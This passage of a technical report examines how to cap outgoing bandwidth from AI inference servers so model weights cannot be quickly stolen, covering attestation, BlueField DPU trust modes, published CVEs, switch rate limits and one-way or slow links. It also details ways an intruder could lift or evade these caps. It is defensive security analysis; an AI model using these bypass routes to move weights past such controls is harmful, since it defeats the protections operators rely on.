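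On Linux, continuous checks often rely on the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files when programs run or read them and records the hashes in a log that the TPM protects. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, sends this log to a verifier, which compares it with a list of approved files. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports that, on servers without a hypervisor, its Keylime setup could detect a violation in under a second and IMA caused no noticeable slowdown even in a demanding test.

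A rate limit, however, is a setting in the kernel's memory, not a file. Root can change it with the standard administration tool, which is probably on the approved list. Keylime's *Attestation Security* lists only startup state, file integrity and the TPM's registers as things Keylime can attest, so Keylime's check may pass even if the limit has been removed. An operator could take the tool off the list, but an intruder can also change the kernel's memory in other ways.

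*TPM-Attest* (2026), a system for detecting cheating in computer games, has the same limitation. IMA measures a program's file when the program starts, so it does not detect code that an attacker later inserts into the program's memory. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews several improvements to IMA and finds that they still depend on a correct kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can stop it from recording new events. The TPM then signs an incomplete record, and the signature is still valid.

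Continuous checks also raise false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected system updates made healthy machines fail the checks, and five vulnerabilities let attackers avoid detection. The experimenters reduced both problems by generating the approved list automatically.

Attestation therefore makes a compromise harder to hide, especially across restarts, but it cannot guarantee that a host limit is still in force. A failed check protects the weights only if something outside the host acts on it. Microsoft blocks communication to and from Azure servers that fail attestation until staff have investigated and repaired them. In the bare-metal design, Keylime cuts a server that fails off from the other machines by revoking its network encryption keys.

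## Network cards and DPUs as enforcers

The network card is the closest place to the host where a limit can be enforced outside the host's operating system. Everything a server sends over the front-end network passes through a card, including RDMA traffic that bypasses the kernel, so the card's hardware can count bytes that the kernel misses. Whether the limit still holds after an attacker breaks into the host depends on who can configure the card.

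On an ordinary NIC, anyone with root on the host can change the card's rate limit through the driver. The card's limit is still better than the kernel's token bucket when an intruder controls only a container with access to RDMA, which bypasses the kernel. The card can slow that container's traffic, and the intruder lacks the permissions to change the limit.

An operator can configure a DPU so that the host cannot change the output limit. Common DPUs do not ship configured this way.

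### How a packet passes through a DPU

NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU plugs into the host like any other network card, but it is a small server with its own administrator accounts. It runs Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. *SkimROOT* (2025), which describes a system that uses the card to filter data from the Large Hadron Collider, lists its hardware as 16 Arm processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory, 128 gigabytes of storage and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second. NVIDIA publishes detailed documentation for its BlueField DPUs.

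NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains how the parts share the work when the Arm cores are in charge. An outgoing packet takes these steps:

1. A program on the host sends data through what looks like an ordinary network card.
2. The packet reaches the embedded switch, a circuit on the DPU that connects the host to the network port.
3. If the packet starts a new flow (a series of packets between the same two programs), the embedded switch passes it to the Arm cores. There a virtual switch, a program that does a switch's job in software, decides what to do with it. NVIDIA calls this route the slow path.
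4. The virtual switch writes a rule for the flow into the embedded switch.
5. Later packets in the flow match the rule, and the embedded switch forwards them without involving the Arm cores. NVIDIA calls this route the fast path.

The cap has to be enforced in the embedded switch, because packets on both the fast and slow paths pass through it. Linux's own token bucket, run on the Arm cores, would count only packets on the slow path. Nearly all the bytes of a long transfer take the fast path, so only a thief's first packet would count against the cap. The hardware can enforce the cap, according to the overview *NVIDIA BlueField DPU*, which lists rate limiting, packet steering and firewalling among the tasks that the card performs without its Arm cores.

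The operator also has to decide which flows share a bucket. If each flow has its own bucket of one megabyte per second, a thief who opens a hundred connections can send a hundred megabytes per second. A single bucket for all traffic from the host prevents this, whatever addresses and connections the thief uses.

*SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to memory and devices that many servers share, gives two reasons for putting security checks on such a card. The card processes every remote request, and the host can submit requests but cannot change the card's rules or stored state. These are two properties of a reference monitor, the classic model of an access check that nobody can avoid or alter. Checks that run as fixed hardware pipelines also take a predictable amount of time, however busy the host is. A reference monitor must also be small enough to test thoroughly, and a DPU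 that runs a full copy of Linux is not.

### NIC mode, DPU mode and zero-trust mode

SADRA's argument assumes that the host cannot reconfigure the card. On a BlueField, this depends on the mode.

In NIC mode, the Arm cores of a BlueField-3 are inactive and the card works as an ordinary NVIDIA network card, so no software on the card can maintain a cap. Operators may choose this mode because it uses less power and improves network performance. NIC mode is also how NVIDIA ships its BlueField-3 SuperNICs, which are sold for the back-end fabric.

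In DPU mode, the default on cards that NVIDIA sells as DPUs, the Arm cores own the card's resources and control the embedded switch. This does not give an output cap enough separation from the host, because NVIDIA classes the host as trusted. The host's administrator can update the card's firmware, reset its interfaces and change its mode. An intruder with root on the host can therefore remove the cap by putting the card into NIC mode, without logging in to the Arm cores.

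In zero-trust mode, which NVIDIA also calls restricted mode, the card runs in DPU mode but the host cannot administer it. The operator has to manage the card through its Arm cores or the DPU's own BMC, which is separate from the server's.

The table shows who can make each change, according to NVIDIA's documentation. "Arm side" covers both the card's operating system and its start-up menu.

| Change of mode | Root on the host | Arm side of the DPU | DPU's BMC | Server's BMC |
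|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPU to NIC | Yes, unless the operator blocks it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIC to DPU | Yes, unless the operator blocks it | Yes, from the start-up menu | Yes | Yes |
| DPU to zero-trust | No | Yes, from the operating system | Yes, but not by default | No |
| Zero-trust to DPU | No | Yes, from the operating system | Yes, but not by default | No |
| Zero-trust to NIC | Not supported directly | Not supported directly | Not supported directly | Not supported directly |

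The entry reads "not by default" because NVIDIA's table lists the DPU's BMC as unable to switch zero-trust mode on or off by default, but the instructions on the same page include a command for doing so. A defender should assume that anyone who controls that BMC can turn the mode off.

The last row offers limited assurance because NVIDIA describes a direct change from zero-trust to NIC mode as unsupported rather than blocked, and warns that the combination "may lead to undefined behavior". An administrator is supposed to return to DPU mode first, reset the whole system and then switch to NIC mode. In zero-trust mode, the setting appears as read-only on the host. However, the server's BMC has its own command for switching to NIC mode, and NVIDIA says that operators cannot lock this command out in DPU mode. An operator who relies on the cap should test whether the card refuses the command in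 zero-trust mode.

A mode change also leaves traces. It takes effect only after a reset of the Arm cores and the network hardware, and NVIDIA recommends turning the power off and on. An intruder with root access can arrange a restart, so the reset requirement does not stop them for long. But the server's network link goes down during the reset, and administrators can no longer reach a DPU that comes back in NIC mode. Equipment outside the server can raise an alarm on either event.

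BlueField also had a separated host mode, in which the DPU acted as an independent server and the host's traffic bypassed the Arm side. SkimROOT still describes it as one of two modes, but NVIDIA now calls it obsolete on DPUs and SuperNICs and warns against using it. It may still appear in some menus.

### What zero-trust mode takes away from the host

NVIDIA lists five operations that the operator can restrict individually:

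- Port ownership: the host cannot make itself the owner of the card's network port.
- Hardware counters: the host cannot read the port's traffic counters.
- Tracer: the host cannot use the card's tracing function.
- RShim: the host loses an interface that gives it access to the registers of the card's Arm processor.
- Firmware: the host cannot install new firmware on the card.

Of these, RShim and firmware matter most for a cap, because the host can use either to change what the card runs. Losing the counters does the defender little harm, because the operator can still check the kernel's own count against the DPU's.

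NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the tool that sets these restrictions, shows that they take effect at different times. The basic restriction applies immediately. The restrictions on the port, counters and tracer need a firmware reset, and the card keeps its RShim interface until the power is cycled. Running the command on a live server therefore does not by itself close the host's route to the Arm processor. From the Arm side, the same tool can list the restrictions on every attached host, so the operator can check them without relying on the host's own reports.

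Zero-trust mode also does not stop the host from logging in to the card with a valid password or key. SkimROOT notes that the host can log in to the BlueField-3 over SSH, the standard protocol for remote administration. This is convenient for a research prototype, but on an enforcer, an intruder who finds the card's password or key in a file on the host could log in to the Arm side and lift the cap or switch zero-trust mode off. The operator has to block SSH logins from the host separately and keep the card's credentials off the host.

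### Cloud providers' cards

Companies that rent out bare-metal servers have a very similar problem, because they must stop customers with root from reaching other customers' networks. Many providers use a card that only they can administer. SADRA names Amazon's AWS Nitro and BlueField as deployed systems that keep security-critical functions out of the host software's control. IBM's cloud uses a programmable AMD DPU for some of its bare-metal servers, according to an IBM executive quoted in AMD's *High-Performance Front-End Networking*. CoreWeave uses DPUs in the same way.

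The best practical argument for DPUs is that providers already use them in large numbers to guard against customers who have root access. This does not show that the cards would withstand a state's intelligence service, since few customers have the means or motive to attack them as hard as one would.

When a developer rents its servers, the provider administers the card, so an intruder with root on the developer's host cannot lift the limit. The developer cannot set it either. Providers normally limit bandwidth to share a network among customers and have no reason of their own to set a limit as low as a megabyte per second, so the developer would have to negotiate that rate and a say in who at the provider may change it.

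### Astra and the back-end network cards

A DPU can limit only the traffic that passes through it, and a large GPU server has several other network cards. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of servers, each built as a slide-in tray. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a parts list for the machine, shows four GPUs and five network adapters in each tray. Four of the adapters are ConnectX-8 cards for the back-end fabric. The fifth is a BlueField-3 DPU for storage and in-band traffic, the host's ordinary network traffic.

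NVIDIA's answer for its next generation is BlueField Astra, which it announced at the CES trade show in January 2026. Astra is part of Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 machine. Each tray has a BlueField-4 DPU with a dedicated connection to every ConnectX-9 SuperNIC, and instructions for the back-end cards take a route that avoids the host:

1. The operator sends a network policy to a management port on the DPU, separate from the ports that carry the server's traffic.
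2. The DPU's Arm cores process the policy.
3. The DPU passes the settings to the SuperNICs over the dedicated connections.
4. The SuperNICs enforce them in hardware.

The host can still send data through the SuperNICs but has no access to their management functions. NVIDIA says this makes it impossible for customers, even with bare-metal access, to tamper with the network's configuration, but its announcement contains no test results or security analysis to support the claim.

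Against weight theft, Astra would mainly be useful for restricting which servers a SuperNIC may reach. A thief could then move weights among the servers that already hold them, but not to a machine outside that group with a looser cap. A low cap on the back-end fabric, such as a megabyte per second, would halt the model, because GPUs that share the work of one large model exchange far more data than customers receive.

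NVIDIA says in its announcement that with Astra, the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the server "for the first time", and that in traditional designs software on the host configures the network cards and the fabric. So on a GB300 or its predecessors, an intruder with root may be able to reconfigure the back-end cards however well the BlueField is locked down. Astra relies on wiring inside the tray, so a software update is unlikely to bring it to existing machines. Operators of those machines need to enforce the fabric's boundary in its switches.

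Astra also relies more on a single component. An intruder who takes over the DPU on a GB300 can lift the front-end cap, while the same break-in on a Vera Rubin tray would open both networks.

### Counting bytes and reading them

A token bucket needs only the length of each packet, so a circuit in the embedded switch can apply one at full speed. Processing the packets' contents takes far more computation, as work by the engineering company Amodo Design shows.

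Amodo Design has used DPUs for both tasks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that it built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit a server tray's bandwidth. Its experiments on contents, reported in *Network Traffic Hashing*, test whether a device can hash every packet on a 400-gigabit link. The hashes would form a compact record of the traffic, which an outside inspector could later use to check what a group of AI servers had been doing.

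The task is demanding because every packet needs its own hash. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second, and if all packets are the minimum size, about 595 million arrive each second. The hashes also have to be long, because with 64-bit hashes two different packets would soon share one by chance. Amodo therefore considered only methods that produce at least 128 bits.

Amodo first ran the hashing programs on the BlueField-3's 16 Arm cores, and none reached the link's speed of 400 gigabits per second. It then used the card's encryption hardware, which can also produce a short authentication code for data without encrypting it. Throughput levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second, or two-fifths of the link's speed, regardless of packet size.

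Each packet had to travel from the card's memory to the encryption circuit and back, because the interface returns the whole packet with its code. The memory therefore carried about twice as much data as the link. The encryption circuit itself was not the bottleneck. NVIDIA advertises encryption at the full 400 gigabits per second, but only for packets that the hardware processes as they pass, without a trip through memory. In that arrangement, software learns only whether a packet passed its check, not the code itself. The code also covers a sequence number, so two identical packets would produce different codes. Amodo concluded that the DPU was not viable for hashing at this speed by either method.

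Two other studies of the same card are consistent with this result. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) moved a program's communication work from the host to a BlueField-3, then ran competing tasks to find the bottleneck. Competition for the DPU's memory reduced performance by 17%, while competing traffic between the host and the DPU made no significant difference. The study attributes the heavy memory traffic to the Arm cores, which apparently cannot receive network data directly in their caches, the small, fast memories next to a processor. *TurboRetry* (2026), a defence against floods of fake connection requests, also measured the card's encryption hardware. It warns that low delay and high throughput are difficult to achieve together when a DPU takes over network tasks from the host.

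An ordinary server with 32 processor cores and a 400-gigabit card did better in Amodo's tests. It could hash standard 1,500-byte packets about as fast as they arrived, but it fell behind on the smallest ones. This approach would need a server on every link, which Amodo notes would take up a lot of space in a data centre.

These limits matter much less on a link that already has a low cap. The 72-GPU node in the worked example needs 1.44 megabytes per second for its answers, and the BlueField-3 hashed about 20 gigabytes per second, roughly 14,000 times as much. An operator could therefore send all outgoing packets through the Arm cores, and even hash them there, while the fast path handles incoming data such as a new model. If the DPU saw the text before encryption, investigators could later use the hashes to check whether a packet had contained the answer the model should have given. On the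 uncapped back-end fabric, the same card can count traffic but cannot hash it at full speed.

### The software on the card

The main weakness of a DPU as an enforcer is how much software it runs. A cap needs only a counter, a clock and a rule, but a BlueField in zero-trust mode has a Linux system, firmware, a BMC and whatever services the operator adds. NVIDIA's guide to deploying zero-trust mode refers to Kubernetes, internet routing protocols and a system for provisioning bare-metal servers. For Astra, NVIDIA describes networking, security monitoring, storage and device management services that all run on the DPU that controls the server's network access.

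Some bugs in this software affect the numbers a defender wants. NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation*, which covers the programming tools for BlueField, describes a fault in a function that reads diagnostic counters. Each reading has a 20-bit number, and whenever that number passed its maximum (about a million) and restarted from zero, the function returned an incomplete batch, so data periodically went missing. This was an ordinary programming error in how the software reported counts, and the hardware that limits traffic was not at fault. But a monitoring system built on that function would have had gaps in its data, and an operator would have had to work out whether a fault or tampering had caused them.

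More serious flaws give an attacker on the host some control over the card. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability, and most have a severity score out of ten.

| Flaw | Published | Weak component | Access the attacker needs | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-25519 | September 2023 | User management in the firmware | A restricted host | Higher privileges | 7.8 |
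| CVE-2025-23256 | September 2025 | Management interface | Local access | Unauthorized changes to the configuration | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-23299 | October 2025 | Management interface | High privileges | Running code of the attacker's choice | Not given here |
| CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 | July 2026 | Command interface | A virtual function (a slice of the card) | Running code on the card | 9.0 |
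| CVE-2026-65094 | July 2026 | Virtual network device | An ordinary user account in a virtual machine | Running code on the affected system | 9.0 |

The 2023 flaw bears directly on zero-trust mode. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25519* (2023), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that a "restricted host" could gain privileges through the flaw. NVIDIA uses that term for a host in zero-trust mode. The mode narrows what the host can attempt, but the software that enforces it can have flaws. NVIDIA has long since fixed this one, and for the BlueField-2's long-term version the fix came with firmware 24.35.3006.

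The September 2025 flaw comes closest to letting an attacker lift a cap. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) describes faulty authorization in the card's management interface, which could let a local attacker change the card's configuration without permission. A rate limit is part of that configuration, but the entry does not say whether this setting was exposed or whether zero-trust mode prevented the attack. The *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* from AhnLab, a South Korean security company, lists the repaired versions as 45.1020 for the main release and 43.3608, 39.5050 and 35.4554 for the three long-term releases.

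Severity scores can understate the risk of flaws in these cards. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Bluefield/ConnectX, High-Priv Exec via Management Interface* (2025) describes a memory error that lets an attacker with high privileges run code. Requiring high privileges normally lowers a flaw's score, because an attacker who has them can already do a lot of damage. But an intruder with root on an inference server already meets that requirement and does not yet control the card, so defenders should rank such flaws higher than the general scores do.

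In both command-interface flaws of July 2026, the card writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) state in identical words that a local user with access to a virtual function could run code on the device. SR-IOV gives virtual functions to virtual machines, so even an intruder confined to one virtual machine might have been able to use these flaws. For CVE-2025-23350, Lutra Security lists 46.3008 as the repaired main release and 43.8002, 39.8002 and 35.8002 as the repaired long-term releases. The flaws affect ordinary ConnectX cards as well as BlueField, because the two product lines share much of their network hardware and firmware.

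The remaining flaw is in VIRTIO-Net, software that lets a BlueField-3 present a standard virtual network card to a virtual machine. According to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*, a user with few privileges could send a malicious message that wrote chosen data to unintended places in memory. NVIDIA found the flaw itself, and nobody had reported an attack using it when NVIDIA disclosed it. The fixed versions are 25.10.6 for the main release and 25.10.2, 24.10.50 and 23.10.23 for the long-term releases. An operator who doesn't use virtual machines can avoid this kind of flaw by leaving VIRTIO-Net off the card.

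Exploiting any of these flaws takes more than root access on the host, and NVIDIA has issued patches, so a fully updated DPU is a real additional obstacle. But new flaws are found regularly, and a state with its own researchers may know of some before NVIDIA does.

### Patching and isolation

Firmware fixes protect a card only once they are installed, and they can arrive late. stack.watch dates the management-interface flaw to October 22, 2025. Dell's advisory on the same flaw, *DSA-2026-121*, came more than two months later, in 2026, and offered a fix for ConnectX cards in its PowerEdge servers. Operators who take firmware only from their server's manufacturer have to wait for that company as well as the card maker.

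The BlueField also has more than one component to update, as NVIDIA lists its firmware and its BMC software separately. NVIDIA maintains long-term versions for up to three years, and for one such version it published releases in October 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. New firmware generally takes effect after a reset, so an operator with thousands of inference servers has to take them out of service in turn. In the meantime, an intruder can target the servers that don't yet have the fix.

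Services on the same card can also endanger each other. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) reports that commercial SmartNICs, or programmable network cards, isolate services poorly. The cards have limited access controls on their memory and no way to divide their accelerators securely. Researchers have shown attacks on popular cards in which one service corrupted another's packets, stole its rules for inspecting traffic or blocked the card's internal bus. An attacker could therefore use a faulty storage service on a DPU to reach the cap, even if the cap's own code had no errors.

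The survey describes a possible remedy called S-NIC, a hardware design that separates functions down to the inner workings of the processor. It needs few changes to the chip and reduces performance only slightly, but it is a research proposal. With the cards now on sale, the operator can get part of the benefit by running only the cap and the software it needs on the DPU, but this means giving up the other services for which many data centres buy DPUs.

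The card may also put the host at risk. *MTS* (2024), a study of how to separate customers' virtual networks, agrees that moving the virtual switch from the host to the card reduces the amount of host software that must be trusted. Nearly 80% of the virtual switches it surveyed ran alongside the host's virtualization layer. But it adds that the newer designs still use one large switch for all customers, often with full privileges and direct access to the host's operating system. An intruder who took over such a switch could use it to break into the host. A badly configured DPU might therefore fail to limit theft of the weights and also give an outside attacker a new route to them.

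### Sharing a chassis with the attacker

Even with perfect software, a DPU sits inside the machine that the intruder controls. It normally exchanges commands and data with the host over PCIe, the internal connection between a computer's processors and its expansion cards. The host can try to abuse every function that the card offers over this connection, as the flaws in the command interface show. The card and the host also share a power supply and a BMC that can reset the machine.

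AMD's Salina DPU has a "bump in the wire" mode that removes most of the contact between the host and the card. The card sits in the path of the network cable and uses PCIe only for power. AMD says that the host needs no driver or agent and that administrators manage the card over the network. The host can then send the DPU only network packets. This is AMD's own description, but the principle is sound, because removing an interface also removes any flaws in it. The card is still in the chassis, so someone with physical access to the server can remove it or plug the cable in elsewhere.

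AMD also describes a separate appliance that contains several DPUs and handles traffic between a group of servers and the network. AMD recommends this where bandwidth and delay matter less, or where only some of the traffic needs protection. The appliance would suit an output cap well, because a link capped at a few megabytes per second needs little bandwidth. It would also put the enforcer entirely outside the attacker's machine.

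Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* goes further and leaves the servers' cards out of the design. Lucid wants to prevent AI companies from secretly training larger models, so it treats the servers' owner as the adversary. It groups the machines into pods of about 72 GPUs and puts a traffic shaper on the link between each pod and the rest of the data centre. The shaper measures only the amount of traffic. When Lucid published the design, it had not yet built it or tested it against attacks.

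Lucid proposes a cap of one gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is too high to protect model weights, because a thief using a pod's full allowance could copy Lucid's six-terabyte example model in about 13 hours. The cap is high mainly because prompts with many images could need up to 60 megabytes per second of incoming data. Lucid estimates that outgoing text needs only one or two megabytes per second. If an operator set a separate output cap of two megabytes per second, the same theft would take about five weeks.

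Lucid also suggests that two parties who distrust each other could install devices they had each built, in series on the same link. A developer could similarly combine a DPU with another company's device outside the server. The stricter of the two limits would apply, and an intruder who exploited a flaw in the DPU would still have to get past the other device, unless the same administrator account gave access to both.

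## Top-of-rack switches and fixed-speed links

The top-of-rack switch connects to the server by a network cable and, unlike a DPU, sits outside the server's chassis. An operator can set the output cap on the switch port, where an intruder with root on the server has no direct access to it. The operator can also use a fixed-speed link slow enough to act as the cap, which no command can raise.

### How a switch limits a port

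Data that leaves a server enters the switch, so switch manuals treat an output cap as a limit on incoming, or "ingress", traffic. Arista's *Quality of Service* and Arista's *Traffic Management*, two chapters of a switch maker's manual, describe these steps:

1. A packet arrives at the port from the server's cable.
2. The switch chip compares the packet's header with a list of classes, which the operator defines by network address and similar fields. The first class that matches determines what happens next.
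3. A token bucket for that class checks the packet against the rate and burst size.
4. The chip forwards the packet if it is within the limit and otherwise drops it.
5. The chip adds the packet to a count of those it passed or those it dropped.

Arista switches drop packets over the rate limit by default. According to Juniper's *Overview of Policers*, however, operators usually have the switch mark these packets, so that equipment further along discards them first if the network is congested. An output cap requires the switch to discard them itself.

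To avoid dropping legitimate traffic, the operator can have the host's kernel keep traffic slightly below the switch's limit. The switch then normally drops almost nothing, so a rising drop count suggests that somebody has removed the kernel's limit.

### Setting a low enough rate

One megabyte per second is eight megabits per second, or 1/50,000 of the speed of a 400-gigabit port. Switch makers already support limits this low. Arista's manual includes an example limit of 512 kilobits (64 kilobytes) per second with a burst size of 96,000 bytes. At that rate, a thief would need 121 days to copy the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek-R1.

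Some switches can enforce much lower limits. Extreme Networks' *Class map policer configuration parameters* gives a range of 22 kilobits to 300 gigabits per second for the company's SLX 9540 switch, which rounds each setting up to the next rate it can achieve. IP Infusion's *Traffic Policing*, part of the manual for the OcNOS switch operating system, gives the same minimum and a maximum of 720 gigabits per second. At 22 kilobits per second, copying the model would take almost eight years.

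Arista warns that when its switches shape traffic to less than 10 megabits per second, rounding can make the actual rate differ from the setting by 20%. A cap of one megabyte (8 megabits) per second might therefore allow 1.2 megabytes, which would shorten the theft from 7.8 days to 6.5. The operator can read the actual rate from the switch and adjust the setting.

None of these manuals gives a minimum rate for a 400- or 800-gigabit port. Arista lists Trident 3 and Tomahawk 2, both from the generation of 100-gigabit ports, as chips that support policing, and Tofino as one that does not. A token bucket only counts bytes, so its lowest rate does not have to rise with the port's speed. A cap of a few megabytes per second is therefore probably possible on the newest ports, but an operator should test the exact model with real traffic before relying on it.

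The choice of unit matters too. Cisco's NX-OS switches accept a rate limit in bits per second, packets per second or a percentage. One percent of a 400-gigabit port is 500 megabytes per second, enough to copy the model in 22 minutes. A limit in packets per second is also a poor output cap, because a thief can fill every packet.

Extreme Networks warns that its switches do not check a limit against the port's speed. If an administrator sets a limit higher than that speed, the switch accepts it, but the limit has no effect. If the limit is below the switch's minimum, the switch changes it to zero, and the operator should test whether zero blocks all traffic or disables the limit.

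The burst size needs as much care as the rate. Juniper's *Determining Proper Burst Size for Traffic Policers* warns that at very low rates, a burst size of five milliseconds of traffic may not fit even two consecutive full-size packets. It suggests ten full-size packets, or about 15,000 bytes on an ordinary network. Extreme Networks defaults to 1.2 seconds of traffic, which is 1.2 megabytes for a cap of one megabyte per second.

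This difference is trivial for one server but not for a large fleet. With the larger burst size, an intruder who controls 10,000 servers can release 12 gigabytes at once, nearly all of the 13-gigabyte copy that 100-fold compression would produce in the worked example. With the smaller burst size, the intruder can release only 150 megabytes.

### Traffic that escapes the limit

A switch limits only the traffic that the operator's rules cover, and Arista's switches apply no such rules to their ports by default. Each set of rules sorts traffic into classes, and a class without a limit passes all its traffic. The last class catches whatever is not IPv4 or IPv6, and it has no limit unless the operator adds one. An intruder with root can send such packets, so the operator should block or limit this class.

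Juniper's limits apply only to packets with a single destination. They do not count multicast packets, which a server sends to several machines at once. An inference server has little reason to send those to customers, and the operator can block them at the port.

The simplest set of rules lets the server send data only to its gateway, at the capped rate, and drops everything else. Each exception for storage, monitoring or software updates gives a thief another possible route.

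Some switches can also allow more traffic than the configured limit because they enforce it separately in several places. A large Juniper switch contains several forwarding engines, the chips that process packets, and each keeps its own bucket. In Juniper's example, an operator sets a limit of 100 megabits per second on a group of cables that the switch treats as one link. If the cables connect to three engines, the switch allows up to 300 megabits per second. On some models, the limit also multiplies when the rules that share it are stored in different sections of the chip's memory.

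Juniper's *Troubleshooting Policer Configuration* (2023) describes a similar fault in an older switch, the QFX3500. A limit on traffic leaving several of its ports could allow twice the configured rate, while the same limit on traffic entering the ports worked correctly. Juniper calls this "expected behavior", so an operator can't assume that an update will fix it. The safest approach is to limit traffic where it enters the switch from the server and then measure the total from all ports.

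Per-port limits have the same weakness as per-server limits, which is that they add up. A machine such as NVIDIA's NVL72 contains 18 trays of four GPUs. If every tray has its own port and each port allows the 1.44 megabytes per second that the whole machine needs, the machine can send 26 megabytes per second. At that rate, a thief could copy DeepSeek-R1 in about seven hours instead of 5.4 days. To prevent this, the operator can give each port an eighteenth of the allowance or put a single limit on the cable that leads out of the rack.

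Port counters can serve as evidence of a theft, but administrators can erase them by accident. On Juniper's switches, editing any rule in a set resets all of that set's counters to zero. A separate machine should therefore collect the counts frequently and record when they reset.

### What a switch can and cannot see

A switch chip reads each packet's length, its source and destination addresses, and a few other header fields. This is enough to cap a server's output and block it from contacting unfamiliar machines. The switch cannot read encrypted content, and even without encryption it does not count a language model's tokens or check that a response matches a request.

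The switch therefore counts both the text and its packaging, and the packaging can be much larger. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the traffic from a group of 256 Nvidia GPUs, using speeds that DeepSeek published for its service. The group produces about 385,000 tokens per second. OpenAI's format for sending answers one token at a time adds labels and identifiers to each token, bringing it to about 250 bytes. At that size, the group would send about 96 megabytes per second.

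A cap at that rate would let a thief copy DeepSeek-R1 in under two hours. If the servers sent only the tokens, at two bytes each with many in each packet, they would need less than one hundredth of that rate. With the cap lowered to match, the same theft would take about ten days. The operator can add the labels on a machine outside the cap, so customers still receive answers in the usual format.

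### Exposure to a hostile server

A switch has no PCIe connection to the server, and the server's BMC cannot reset it. An intruder with root on the server cannot install firmware on the switch through a driver, as they could on an ordinary network card. They can only send it packets, most of which the switch chip forwards or drops without passing them to any software.

Some packets do reach software, because a switch has its own processor and operating system to handle messages that help run the network. Arista names several protocols that produce such messages, including LLDP, which neighbouring devices use to identify themselves, and OSPF, which they use to exchange routes. A hostile server can send malformed versions of these messages to try to trigger a bug.

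Arista's switches limit how quickly these messages reach the processor, and administrators cannot remove that limit entirely. It protects against floods, but a single malformed message could still trigger a bug. The operator can reduce the risk further by turning off every protocol that the server's port does not need. For example, an inference server rarely needs to exchange routes with its switch.

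The switch therefore offers a hostile server fewer ways in than a DPU does, but taking over the switch lifts the cap on every server in the rack instead of just one. An intruder who controls the switch could also falsify its counters or make the settings look unchanged.

### Attacks on network equipment

State-backed groups already break into switches and routers. In 2024 the security company Sygnia reported that Velvet Ant, a group it linked to China, had used a previously unknown flaw in Cisco's Nexus data-centre switches. The flaw let a switch administrator run commands on the Linux system underneath the normal interface. Velvet Ant used it to install malware there, where defenders seldom look.

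In March 2025, the security company Mandiant reported that another group with suspected links to China had put backdoors on Juniper routers. One of the backdoors could turn off the router's logging. The routers ran outdated hardware and software that Juniper no longer supported.

Both groups obtained valid administrator credentials before they installed their malware. The cases show that a cap on a switch depends on the security of its administrators' accounts, and that a state's intelligence service may be able to hide after breaking in. Neither case shows that an intruder can take over a switch merely by sending packets through it.

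### Limits that no command can raise

The operator can remove this dependence by using hardware that cannot run at a higher rate, most simply a slow link. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy the model in the worked example using the link's full capacity.

| Link | Maximum rate | Full weights (671 GB) | 16-fold compression (84 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial cable at 115,200 bits per second | 11.5 kilobytes per second | 1.8 years | 84 days |
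| 10-megabit Ethernet | 1.25 megabytes per second | 6.2 days | 19 hours |
| 100-megabit Ethernet | 12.5 megabytes per second | 15 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 1-gigabit Ethernet | 125 megabytes per second | 1.5 hours | 11 minutes |

The 72-GPU node needs 1.44 megabytes per second at its peak, slightly more than 10-megabit Ethernet can carry. The next standard speed is 100 megabits, so an operator can use that link and set a lower limit on the switch. If an intruder removes the switch's limit, the theft still takes 15 hours, compared with 13 seconds on a 400-gigabit link.

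The limit must come from a device that supports only a slow speed, placed where all outgoing traffic has to pass through it. Many Ethernet ports support several speeds, and an administrator can change the speed with a command, so a 100-megabit setting on a gigabit port is just another software limit.

A purpose-built device can provide rates between the standard speeds. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure, can release data at a fixed pace without running an operating system. Cankaya proposes a similar device to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that a foreign inspector could check how the owner uses the AI chips. An "active" version would receive each packet, remove unnecessary header information and send the packet on at a controlled time.

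An FPGA's rate is fixed only if nobody can reconfigure the chip over the network. Its configuration should therefore be stored in memory that can be written only through a connector on the device. Someone who can open the rack could still change the rate or bypass the device with a cable, so this kind of limit relies on locks, guards and inspections.

Even a tightly controlled link leaves hidden channels, such as small variations in packet timing. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second could pass unnoticed through a well-designed device of this type, though this estimate still needs testing on real traffic. Copying DeepSeek-R1 at that rate would take about 1,700 years.

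#### Fast in, slow out

An ordinary slow link is slow in both directions. Loading a 671-gigabyte model over 10-megabit Ethernet would take six days, and long prompts would be slow to arrive. The operator can solve this with two links, a fast one that carries data only towards the servers and a slow one that carries answers out.

The fast link can be a data diode, an optical fibre with a transmitter at the outer end and only a receiver at the servers' end. An intruder on the servers cannot send anything back through it because the servers' end has no light source. Cankaya mentions a commercial network-monitoring device that already contains data diodes.

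A one-way link needs software that works without replies from the receiver. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, requires the receiver to acknowledge what it has received, often once for every two packets. For a 671-gigabyte model, the acknowledgments would total at least nine gigabytes and occupy a 10-megabit return link for more than two hours. A one-way protocol avoids acknowledgments by sending extra data, which the receiver uses to repair any losses.

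### The limit in the SL5 draft

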